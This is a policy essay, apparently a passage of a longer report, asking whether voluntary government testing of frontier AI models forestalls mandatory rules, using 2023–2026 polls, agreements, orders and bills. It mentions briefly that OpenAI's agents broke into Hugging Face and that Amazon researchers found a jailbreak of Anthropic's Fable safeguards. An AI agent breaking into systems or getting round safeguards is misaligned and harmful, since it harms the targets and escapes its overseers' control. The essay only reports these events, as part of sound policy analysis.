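A majority of likely voters say testing should be compulsory, even just after reading that AI companies already take part. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely voters taken on 10 and 11 June. Respondents read that the federal government had been working with major AI companies to test the most advanced models before release, and 59 per cent supported such testing while 23 per cent opposed it. Two questions later, when asked to choose between voluntary and required government review, 65 per cent chose required review and 22 per cent chose voluntary. Required review had the support of 70 per cent of Democrats and 62 per cent of Republicans.

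Younger voters were less sure, with only 50 per cent of those aged 18 to 34 preferring required review, according to *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the institute's report on the survey. The institute works to influence AI policy, so it has a stake in the results. The question about required review didn't mention any costs, although the two questions before it did. One of those earlier questions also described an executive order on safety review as still under consideration by officials, eight days after President Trump had signed the June order.

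The survey can't show whether voluntary testing reduces the demand for a mandate, because everyone in it read the same introduction. Without the introduction, the share choosing required review might have been 75 per cent or 60 per cent, and only a comparison group that hadn't read it could show which.

In the same survey, 63 per cent wanted a temporary ban on building more powerful AI systems when the only other choice was no regulation, but support fell to 21 per cent when the alternative was mandatory safety measures. People seem willing to give up a drastic rule for a milder one, much as Malhotra and colleagues found. But the milder option here was also compulsory, and the institute never asked people to choose between a ban and a voluntary programme.

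Most Republican voters would support a mandate, judging by a poll from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) reported in May that 71 per cent of them preferred mandatory testing, 17 per cent preferred voluntary testing and 12 per cent wanted companies to release models without testing.

Support looks even higher when pollsters don't offer an alternative. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that in June, 89 per cent of adults supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80 per cent would let the federal government block a system found to pose a risk. Survey respondents can agree with such a proposal without giving anything up, so these figures probably overstate how much people would do to get it.

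The University of Maryland gave survey respondents arguments on both sides before asking whether AI programs that make decisions should have to pass a government test before use. In response, 79 per cent said they should, compared with 81 per cent in 2024. Support for compulsory tests has therefore hardly changed since CAISI's first agreements. This is only weak evidence against the idea that voluntary testing forestalls regulation, because the question covered much more than frontier models and few respondents can have known about the agreements.

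Some people don't see voluntary and compulsory rules as alternatives. Gallup found that 54 per cent of Americans thought the government should create rules for AI companies, while 53 per cent thought companies should create shared rules. These figures add up to more than 100, so some people chose both. Only 16 per cent would let each company write its own rules, and 72 per cent wanted independent experts to conduct safety tests.

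### What applies to AI, and how to find out

The promises in Malhotra and colleagues' scenarios were simpler than any an AI developer could make. Respondents read that every company would keep its promise, and sometimes exactly what this would achieve, such as 60 per cent fewer birds killed by wind turbines. Nobody can give voters such a figure for how much voluntary testing reduces the chance of a disastrous cyberattack.

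The environmental rules also had obvious costs for ordinary people, including higher food prices and lost jobs, which respondents read about before they answered. A voluntary programme offered a way to avoid these costs. Most voters wouldn't notice any cost from mandatory testing of a few AI models, so they have less reason to settle for voluntary testing.

None of the scenarios included an accident, either. The AI polls from May and June don't measure opinion after one, because they came before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

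An experiment could settle much of this question for public opinion. Researchers would randomly assign each participant to read one of five descriptions. A control group would read only an explanation of what frontier models are. The other four groups would also read that either all or half of the leading developers let the government test their models, and that the testing is either deep or shallow. In the deep version, officials would get models with the safeguards removed, and developers would fix serious flaws before release. In the shallow version, officials would only try out the finished product.

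Each participant would then say whether they supported one rule, either mandatory pre-release review or licensing. Asking only once would keep participants from changing their answers to please the researchers, and asking about only one rule would keep opinions of licensing from affecting opinions of review. If voluntary testing forestalls rules by changing public opinion, the four groups that read about testing should support the rules less than the control group does. If testing instead makes mandatory review more likely, those groups should support review more than the control group does, even if they support licensing less.

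The experiment should also measure what people are willing to do, because someone can favour a rule without doing anything to support it. Researchers could invite participants to send a message to their member of Congress and count how many do. A month later, they could also describe an accident to half the participants and check whether any effect of voluntary testing remains.

The study would need a large sample. In the Walmart experiment, 3 points was about one seventh of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary, so the standard deviation was about 21 points. If answers about AI vary as much, researchers would need roughly 770 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 3-point difference. Testing five descriptions with two rules would take ten groups, or about 7,700 people.

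Detecting a 10-point difference would take far fewer people, about 70 in each group. Researchers could therefore run the same experiment on 700 state legislators and congressional staff, fewer officials than answered Malhotra and colleagues' first survey. That sample would be large enough to detect an effect as large as the one those officials showed, but probably not one as small as Kim and colleagues found among the public.

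## Did developers join when regulation threatened? The record from 2023 to 2026

If developers volunteer to forestall a mandate, we would expect them to join, or offer more, when the background threat (the chance of a mandate if they do nothing) rises. We would then expect governments to hold off on imposing one. The dates of offers, bills and orders since 2023 allow only a rough test of both predictions, because there have been few rounds of volunteering and the same companies appear in most of them.

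When a developer offers testing soon after a threat of regulation, the timing alone doesn't show that the two are connected. In July 2026, for example, members of Congress introduced three bills on frontier models in three days, so anything a developer announced that week would have closely followed a threat. It is more useful to know when talks began and whether officials dropped a plan they would otherwise have carried out.

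| Period | Threat of a mandate | What developers offered | What governments did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to October 2023 | Talk in the Senate of licensing AI developers | Safety commitments to the White House | President Biden required developers to report test results |
| August and September 2024 | California's SB 1047 | Testing agreements from Anthropic and OpenAI | The Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule; California's governor vetoed SB 1047 |
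| 2025 | Lower federal threat, higher state threat | Continued testing, no new agreements with CAISI | President Trump revoked Biden's order but kept the testing body |
| May and June 2026 | Reports of a possible mandatory review | Agreements from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Trump ordered a voluntary scheme, then restricted Anthropic's models |
| July and August 2026 | Bills in Congress, a possible new watchdog | Talks with officials on a testing framework | Officials completed the framework as a voluntary scheme |
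| September to November 2026 | Calls for rules, then Democratic election victories | The White House accord | The Speaker of the House offered no legislation; other members introduced bills |

### The first offers, in 2023 and 2024

The first round, the White House commitments of July 2023, did not prevent regulation. That October, President Biden required developers of the most powerful models to report their test results. The commitments may still have softened that rule, since it mostly covered tests that the companies had already promised to run.

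Congress, by contrast, passed nothing. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, write that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine private forums that gave technology executives extraordinary access to senators. They think the secrecy contributed to the failure of the bills that followed, while Schumer blamed Republicans for abandoning negotiations. Government testing of frontier models would have been no substitute for some of those bills, such as the ones on political advertising and personal data. Congress therefore seems to have failed to act for broader reasons than anything developers had volunteered to do.

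The agreements of August 2024 may look like a response to the threat of regulation. The US AI Safety Institute announced them on 29 August, one day after California's Assembly passed SB 1047, the stricter predecessor of SB 53. OpenAI had opposed the bill and argued for federal rules instead. When the agreements were announced, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it was important for testing to happen at the national level.

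But Altman had disclosed about four weeks earlier that OpenAI was working on an agreement, after five senators asked the company to let the government test its next model. The Assembly's vote can't have started those talks, though the bill itself might have, since it had been before the legislature since February. Anthropic had told the governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, so it had little reason to sign an agreement with a federal agency to stop the bill.

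Eleven days after the announcement, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring regular reports from developers of the largest models. It never completed the rule, though hardly out of restraint. In California, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 a month after the agreements. His veto message mentioned the institute as a body already preparing guidance on national security risks, which is the closest any official came in 2024 to citing federal safety work as a reason not to regulate. But he was referring to the institute's guidance rather than its testing agreements, and his main objection was to the bill's design.

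### Testing without much of a federal threat

The threat of federal regulation fell sharply in January 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's order. By July, the president's main advisers on AI were advocating rapid deployment and minimal regulation, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI and Anthropic still kept submitting models and later renegotiated their agreements, which suggests that fear of a federal mandate was not their only reason to volunteer.

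One possible reason is that continuing costs less than joining. In the earlier example, a mandate would cost a developer 100 and volunteering cost 10, so a 5 per cent threat could never justify volunteering. Suppose a developer has already built secure access for the testers, so continuing costs only 3. Continuing is then worthwhile if it cuts the threat from 5 per cent to below 2. A newcomer facing the full cost of 10 would still stay out. CAISI added no developers between August 2024 and May 2026, which matches this explanation.

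Some threat of regulation remained. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill that would have given the Energy Department 90 days to start standardised, and in some cases classified, evaluations of advanced models. States were passing their own laws. A developer could also have been thinking about the next president, who might want a mandate more than Trump did.

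Congress was willing to fund voluntary testing. The 2026 spending package allowed up to $10 million for CAISI and largely rejected the cuts to science that Trump had requested, according to *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). Legislators can evidently support voluntary testing when they have no immediate plans to require it.

### Three agreements in May 2026

On 4 May 2026, the press reported that the White House was considering a review of new models before release, possibly a mandatory one. The next day, CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The timing alone does not show that the companies rushed to sign in response.

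The companies can't have negotiated these agreements in a day. The agreements cover unreleased models and allow testing in classified environments, and lawyers on both sides would have needed much longer to settle the terms. So the companies were not responding to the press reports. They could still have been responding to the plan the reports described, because large developers talk to the White House often and may have heard about a possible mandate weeks before journalists did.

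The date of the announcement doesn't show whether the talks began before or after officials started to consider a mandate. The threat of a mandate explains little if the talks began in 2025, when the administration wanted as little regulation as possible, but it may explain a good deal if they began in April. CAISI was also renegotiating its two older agreements to suit the new administration, and it may simply have invited more companies to sign on similar terms.

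CAISI's voluntary agreements did not satisfy Americans for Responsible Innovation, which regarded them as a starting point for compulsory rules. CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* reports that on 11 May, six days after the announcement, the group asked the administration to deny government contracts to developers whose models failed a security review. It also wanted CAISI to lead the work on mandatory requirements and Congress to create a permanent enforcement office in the Commerce Department. The requirements would have applied to companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing power to train frontier models or earn at least $500 million a year from AI.

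### How the June order took shape

Trump was expected to sign the draft order, with its 90-day limit, on 21 May, but the White House cancelled the signing. According to Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*, officials were still debating how to balance oversight against innovation. On 2 June Trump signed the milder version, with its 30-day limit and its clause on licensing.

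These four weeks fit the argument that voluntary testing forestalls stricter regulation better than anything else since 2023. Officials considered a mandate, three more developers agreed to testing, and the president chose a voluntary scheme.

But developers were also lobbying, which a company can do whether or not it lets CAISI test its models. Some reportedly argued for a 14-day limit. David Sacks's warning to the president about China would have been just as strong if nobody had signed in May, and the public explanations for the lighter order are mostly about innovation and China. To credit the agreements, one would want evidence that an official who favoured mandatory review dropped that position because the companies had signed.

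Some developers also wanted more regulation than Trump was offering. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reports that Altman was in Congress the day after Trump signed the order, promoting OpenAI's proposals, which included mandatory review of models. AI companies had hoped the order would strengthen their case for a federal law, and one person familiar with the industry's thinking complained that it "didn't achieve what a lot of companies were hoping for". *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to the order by proposing mandatory third-party testing. OpenAI and Anthropic had been volunteering for testing the longest, and their requests for a mandate just as the White House ruled one out suggest that avoiding one was not their main aim. They may have hoped for federal preemption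 of state laws in return, but in that case they were still using voluntary testing to get a federal law rather than to prevent one.

Legislators also didn't wait to see how the order worked. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released their draft bill two days after Trump signed it. They must have written most of the bill's nearly 270 pages before then, so the timing shows only that the order didn't make them reconsider. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, told Semafor that before the order "we were willing to talk". If she meant that the order had made Democrats less willing to negotiate, it may have delayed legislation by annoying them rather than by making legislation seem less necessary.

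### Restrictions on companies that had volunteered

The strongest evidence against forbearance is what the administration did in the rest of June, after signing the voluntary order. It imposed export controls that forced Anthropic, which had been letting the government test its models for almost two years, to withdraw public access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

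The June order's clause on licensing doesn't take away powers that officials have under other laws. The government could therefore promise not to create a licensing scheme and, in the same month, stop the public from using a particular model.

Lau and colleagues describe sharp opposition to the controls. A bipartisan group of legislators demanded to know their legal basis, and the company Legion LegalTech sued. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider. Someone who believes in forbearance could fairly reply that the controls were brief and applied to particular models, while the mandate developers feared would be permanent and apply to the whole industry. But that difference may not reassure a company that loses its newest product for a few weeks.

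The episode may also have made the threat more credible. A developer that saw Anthropic's models go offline would have had good reason to want an agreed procedure with a 30-day limit. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the White House was in "advanced talks" with developers about voluntary standards by 1 July. Those talks began before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in mid-July, so that attack can't explain them.

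The threat of regulation may well have influenced how the White House's talks with developers ended. Bloomberg reported on 17 July that officials were considering an independent regulator for AI models, based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers. Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on testing before deployment on 21 July, and two days later other members introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems. The White House sent developers its draft framework for comment by 27 July and finished it on 3 August. The next day it met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to end the confusion about the rules for frontier models (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

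Developers cooperated while the threat of regulation was rising. But the June order had already set an early August deadline for the framework, so officials would probably have finished it then even if the threat had not been rising.

### One accord with two names

News reports on the September commitments use two names, "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" and "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", for the same document. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* gives the full title, which joins the two names with a colon, and describes the agreement as one page long. Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* also uses both names for the document that Trump posted online.

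Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it with Trump on 29 September 2026. They agreed to set up four layers of control:

1. internal controls on what models can do and how they behave, covering cyber, biological and chemical dangers and unintended hacking;
2. an internal team to check that the controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors to receive reports and make sure that problems get fixed.

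None of these gives the government access to a model, so the accord adds nothing to officials' pre-deployment testing. It also creates no new legal requirement, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Its signatories differ from CAISI's partners. Microsoft has an agreement with CAISI, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting without signing the accord. Nvidia and Meta signed it, though neither was a CAISI partner in May.

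If the accord was meant to forestall a mandate, it matters how likely one was at the time. OpenAI asked for mandatory rules on 9 September, and on 12 September Amodei called for slower development, with Altman and others agreeing. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Trump replied on 14 September by asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reports that Speaker Mike Johnson thought emergency legislation would mean losing the race with China, and that Sacks told companies to go ahead and regulate themselves but to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". The House was about to leave for a recess until after the November elections.

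A federal mandate was therefore very unlikely that autumn. Developers who looked further ahead had more to worry about, because the elections might give Congress to the Democrats and states were still legislating. They could have signed the accord to head off that later threat. But the accord can't have caused Trump and Johnson to oppose a mandate, because both had already opposed one two weeks before anyone signed.

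The government did almost the reverse of what the bargaining models assume. Some of the firms asked for rules, and the president offered them a voluntary accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the White House's terms as three instructions: press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

The companies didn't get a promise that the government would hold off on regulation either. The accord's text, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, says that as the technology develops "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A company determined to avoid a statute would probably have tried to keep that sentence out. But a statute that codified those four steps would be mild, and companies that had already taken them would find it easy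 to obey.

### Senator Cruz and the 45-day bill

Also on 29 September, Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, blocked a bill that would have given the government access to new models for 45 days before release, 50% longer than the limit in the June order. Speaker Johnson, who appeared beside Trump and the executives that day, promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

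Congress probably didn't drop the mandate in exchange for the companies' volunteering at the White House the same day. Cruz probably would have stopped the bill even if the companies hadn't signed, because he already had a different, narrower bill in mind. By the middle of September he was working on it with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and the majority leader, John Thune. Cruz described their aim as legislation on "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", Semafor reported.

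The two approaches also differed in substance. In Reuters' *'I'm not a doomer'*, an interview published on 17 September, Warner said that much of the Klobuchar and Cruz bill dealt with reporting incidents after they happened, and that Congress couldn't wait for an incident. He wanted safety protocols first. This disagreement over which law to pass began before the accord.

Other Republicans gave reasons that had nothing to do with voluntary testing. One told Reuters that he was for limited government, and another wanted to let the private sector compete and grow first. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress two weeks before the signing, and Trump still opposed regulation. Because Cruz objected, the Senate didn't vote on the bill, so there is no tally to show whether the accord had won over any undecided senators.

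### What a president can promise

Even if Trump had wanted to trade forbearance for voluntary testing, he could not have guaranteed that Congress or a later president would also hold back. An executive order directs the executive branch, using the president's powers under the Constitution or statutes. Congress doesn't need his permission to pass a bill that contradicts the order, and if the bill becomes law, it overrides the order. The next president can also revoke the order with a signature. Trump revoked Biden's AI order soon after returning to office, according to AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing* (2026).

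A later Congress can also repeal a statute, but a statute lasts longer in practice because repeal usually takes majorities in both chambers and the president's agreement. Developers who wanted dependable protection from a mandate would therefore need a law. This may help explain why some of them went to Congress the day after Trump signed the June order.

CAISI's future is insecure for the same reason. Congress funds it but has never formally authorised it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. A later president could close it or direct it to help design a mandate.

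A president can still offer not to use the powers he has, and to veto bills. Trump's term ends in January 2029, about two years and seven months after he signed the June order. Developers replace their leading models at least once a year, so a delay that long would be valuable to them, even with no promise about what comes afterwards. But they can't enforce either offer. The export controls of June 2026 show how quickly an administration can return to powers it had seemed willing to leave unused.

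### The elections and the American AI Security Act

On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. The background threat of regulation rose, for reasons that had little to do with what developers had volunteered. Crowell & Moring report that 56 per cent of voters in an exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Much of that concern is about electricity prices and land, which safety testing does not address.

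A week later Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act. Under the bill, as described in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the Commerce Department would write regulations for covered models with the Defense Department, the NSA and others. Before releasing such a model, or after modifying it substantially, a developer would have to give the NSA access to it, along with information about its training, safety tests and planned deployment. The NSA would look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

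The NSA would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead with the release.

This goes well beyond a duty to show officials a model. Developers would have to follow the agency's recommendations, so it could hold up a release, and the bill covers several dangers that the June order leaves out. The bill still resembles the voluntary scheme. The NSA already decides which models the order covers, and the order has the same 30-day limit. Gottheimer argues that private testers can't replace the government because they lack the capacity and the security clearances. A legislator who wants the NSA to review models can make that argument more easily once the agency has started doing so. On this point the record supports the view that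 volunteering brings mandatory rules closer.

The accord didn't discourage the bill's sponsors. Gottheimer had announced the bill on 18 September, eleven days before the signing, and he introduced it six weeks after the signing. Warner and two other Senate Democrats also put forward an Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act that autumn, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen House members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with leaders from both parties.

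It will be hard to turn any of this into law. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so they need at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoes a bill, they need two thirds of each chamber to override him, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. They would then need 11 Republicans in the Senate and, because they have at least 259 seats in the House, up to 31 there. The FRONTIER Act, one of the most prominent bipartisan bills, had 11 co-sponsors in mid-November.

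Trump might sign a mandate, or Democrats could attach one to a bill he needs, as members of both parties have been trying to attach chip export controls to the annual defence bill. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), published on 4 December, reported no clear consensus on what a final bill would contain. Legislators had not settled whether federal rules should preempt state ones or whether the Senate needs a new committee on AI. But Nat Purser, who works for a research institute that favours compulsory audits, saw "real dealmaking potential" in the next Congress, because the public has become more engaged and states are passing laws.

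A mandate that Trump actively opposes looks unlikely before 2029. If none passes, his veto will be enough to explain why, so the absence of a law won't prove that the accord or CAISI's testing forestalled one. But the elections make the first prediction easier to test. If developers respond to threats, they should offer the government noticeably more in 2027 than they did in 2025, such as longer access or permission to publish the results.

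### Britain's missing bill

Testing was more clearly separate from regulation in Britain. Rishi Sunak's government had said it wouldn't rush to regulate AI, and in November 2023 it got leading developers to agree that governments should help test new models before release. But by April 2024, Google DeepMind was reportedly the only large developer to have given the British institute early access. This fits the forestalling argument, which predicts that developers will participate less when the threat of regulation is weak.

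Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a bill would make the voluntary testing agreements legally binding. By the end of the year UK AISI had tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. This again fits the prediction, but both companies had also signed agreements with the American institute by then, and the two institutes did some of the testing together. Anthropic had also already let UK AISI test a model in the spring, before Labour took office.

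The promised bill didn't arrive, but testing continued. Voluntary testing may have forestalled the law, because ministers could defend the delay by saying that officials were already examining the most dangerous models. But ministers reportedly held the bill back to stay in step with the Trump administration, a reason they would have had even if no company had volunteered. Kyle also planned to base the law on the voluntary agreements, so at that stage testing wasn't making him less interested in legislation.

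The British case is more informative about developers. They kept giving early access to a government that had no law, no bill before Parliament and far less influence over their business than Washington has. They may still have feared a bill, since Labour had not given up its promise to regulate. But UK AISI also has several times CAISI's budget and finds flaws that companies then fix, so developers who value expert testing would want to keep the arrangement even if the risk of a law were small. Britain's voluntary testing might also help to produce an American mandate, since Warner told Reuters that British safety protocols could serve as a template for the United States.

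### Alarm, expertise, contracts and goodwill

Alarm about Anthropic's Mythos among both companies and officials could also explain the American events of May and June 2026. CNA reported at the time that the White House was struggling with the implications of a model that could make complex cyberattacks quicker and easier. Officials would have wanted to see such models early, and developers would have wanted help finding out what their own models could do. If so, the threat of a mandate and the three new agreements had a common cause, and neither necessarily led to the other.

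The June order fits this explanation well, because it defines the models it covers solely by their hacking ability, which is what made Mythos alarming. An administration that only wanted to satisfy public demand for regulation would have had little reason to leave out biological weapons. Microsoft's participation also fits, since criminals with a better hacking model would use it against Microsoft's software.

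However, a company could sign both out of alarm and out of fear of regulation, because a frightening model makes testing more useful and a mandate more likely. We could tell the two motives apart if a threat of regulation arose without any new danger. The elections of November 2026 come close to that, because they changed who controls Congress without changing what any model can do. If developers offer more in early 2027 without a new cause for alarm like Mythos or Hugging Face, they will probably be responding to the politics.

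Access to government expertise best explains why OpenAI and Anthropic kept testing with the government in 2025, when the threat of federal regulation was low. Government testers know things about weapons and foreign hackers that a company can't easily learn, and they charge nothing. Expertise explains less well why Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined later. They could have had the same free help a year earlier, so something else must have changed by May 2026, whether that was Mythos, the threat of a mandate or CAISI's readiness to take on more companies.

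Developers may also have agreed to testing to help them win government contracts, but the dates don't strongly support this. In mid-2025 the Defense Department awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Google and xAI had no agreement with CAISI until about ten months later, so testing was evidently not a condition of the contracts. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed such a condition in May 2026, which also suggests that none existed before then. A company might still expect cooperation to help it win the next contract.

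Anthropic was one of the first two companies to volunteer, but the goodwill seems to have given it little protection in June 2026. Cooperation may instead have given the larger developers some influence. They saw the August framework in draft and could comment on it, whereas smaller developers, Nolan reports, were unhappy that the government was keeping the rules private. A developer that expects some government action has good reason to join those talks, because it can try to make the eventual rules cheaper for itself to follow. This is true even if it doesn't believe that volunteering will prevent them.

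## What holdouts, bad test results and accidents do to the bargain

The earlier condition for joining assumes that one developer can lower the chance of a mandate by volunteering. In practice, several developers decide whether to volunteer, and each one's gain depends on what the others do.

### Five developers and one threat

Suppose joining costs each of five developers 10, and a mandate would cost each of them 100. If enough of them join, the chance of a mandate falls from 0.4 to 0.2, which saves every developer 20 on average, including any that stayed out. If too few join, the chance stays at 0.4 and the members have each spent 10 for nothing.

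| How many must join | Who joins | Expected cost to a member | Expected cost to an outsider | Does it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | All five | 30 | None outside | Yes, because a developer that left would expect to pay 40 |
| Four | All five | 30 | None outside | No, because a developer that left would expect to pay only 20 |
| Four | Four | 30 | 20 | Yes, because the scheme needs every member |
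| Four or five | Nobody | No members | 40 | Yes, because a developer that joined alone would expect to pay 50 |
| Five, but one can't be reached | The other four | 50 | 40 | No, because each member would save 10 by leaving |

If all five must join, none has a reason to leave once they all have, but none wants to go first. They could solve this by signing together, as the six companies did with the September accord. But OpenAI and Anthropic signed with CAISI in 2024, when no other developer had. Either they thought two companies were enough to influence officials, or they had reasons to join that didn't depend on forestalling a rule.

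If four developers are enough to sustain the scheme, every developer would rather be the fifth and stay out. But the scheme fails if two of them hold out, each hoping that the other will join.

In the example so far, the threat of a mandate falls all at once, when the last necessary member joins. If each new member instead cut the chance of a mandate by 4 points, joining would save a developer 4 and cost it 10. Nobody would join, although all five would be better off if they all did. The experiments on breadth suggest something in between, since officials' support for regulation fell noticeably further when the last few companies joined. Much of the benefit is therefore lost if the last developer never joins.

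Dawson and Segerson (*Land Economics*, 2008) studied the same problem for polluters. In their simplest example, two identical firms each emit 10 units, and a regulator wants to cut the total from 20 to 16. If the firms don't do this voluntarily, she will tax emissions at $4 a unit. Under the tax, each firm would cut its emissions to 8 units and make a profit of $64.

If only one firm volunteers, it has to make the whole cut itself and earns $84, while the other firm changes nothing and earns $100. The volunteer would like to swap places, but it continues because $84 is still better than $64. If both volunteered, each would earn $96, but either could then quit and earn $100.

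Dawson and Segerson show that when there are many firms, an agreement that meets the target is stable only with the smallest number of members for which volunteering pays. Such an agreement always exists, so free-riding doesn't destroy the voluntary approach, but it does make it wasteful. In the example, the cut costs $16 when one firm makes it alone and $8 when two share it. If the regulator instead wants to cut emissions to 12, it is also stable for no firm to volunteer.

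Their result is more encouraging for pollution than for AI, because a firm that volunteers can make up for one that doesn't by cutting its own pollution further. But officials who examine OpenAI's models twice as carefully learn nothing about another firm's model that they have never seen, which may be the one that helps somebody attack a hospital.

### Who is outside American testing

Meta is the most prominent American developer that wasn't among CAISI's five partners in May 2026. It may have started submitting models under the August framework since then without outsiders knowing, because participants don't have to identify themselves.

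Secret membership weakens the case that voluntary testing forestalls stricter regulation, though it may suit a company. Legislators can't give an industry credit for joining if they don't know which companies have joined, and developers can't easily make their own participation depend on their rivals'.

None of CAISI's partners is Chinese. One of CAISI's tasks is to evaluate foreign models, according to Transformer, but without an agreement it can examine only those it can already get hold of. Replacing voluntary testing with a statute wouldn't close that gap, because an American law on pre-release review would have little power over a company that builds its models in Beijing. A statute could, however, close the gap left by Meta. Holdouts therefore weaken the argument that voluntary testing forestalls stricter regulation mainly when a mandate would bind them.

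Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its publisher can't add a safeguard to their copies or switch them off, as a company can with a model it runs on its own computers. Testing before release therefore matters more for open-weight models, but the August review reportedly exempts them.

A government could deal with American holdouts by applying the mandate only to developers that had refused testing. In the example, a holdout would then expect to pay 40 and a member only 10, so joining would be the better choice whatever the others did. The Environmental Protection Agency did something similar when it inspected volunteers less often. The administration could likewise treat cooperative companies more leniently when something goes wrong, a choice it faced with two of them in June 2026.

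### The order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable, which was for the public, has strong safeguards against helping hackers. Mythos has fewer and went to a small group of trusted organisations. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that in the weeks before the launch, the US government, UK AISI and private testers helped the company attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the launch several times and that officials hadn't objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

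So Anthropic had done most of what a volunteer could do, but some officials had already lost trust in it. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the NSA wanted emergency export controls even before the launch. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to an earlier version of Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of links to China.

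Then researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, on 11 June. The two sides give different accounts of the next day. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said it was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes, and was given no details of the threat. The Commerce Department's letter arrived just after 5 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

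The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds: a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on goods that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The letter applied well beyond those countries, requiring a licence before any foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, could use the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it blocked access for everyone.

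Both grounds are open to challenge. Commerce told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export unless technology or source code is transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who types a question into Fable never sees its weights, architecture or code. The letter also depended on Commerce already having power over remote access, which a bill before Congress would grant.

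### What the test results had to do with it

The evidence that prompted the order came from another company, and CAISI's own tests seem to have had little influence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that CAISI's researchers examined the safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI isn't publishing assessments that would let anyone check Anthropic's account.

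Anthropic also repeated the work in Amazon's report with other models. In one case Fable had written code to exploit a software flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Anthropic's own much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic has an interest in this result, but the claim is specific enough for others to test. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained.

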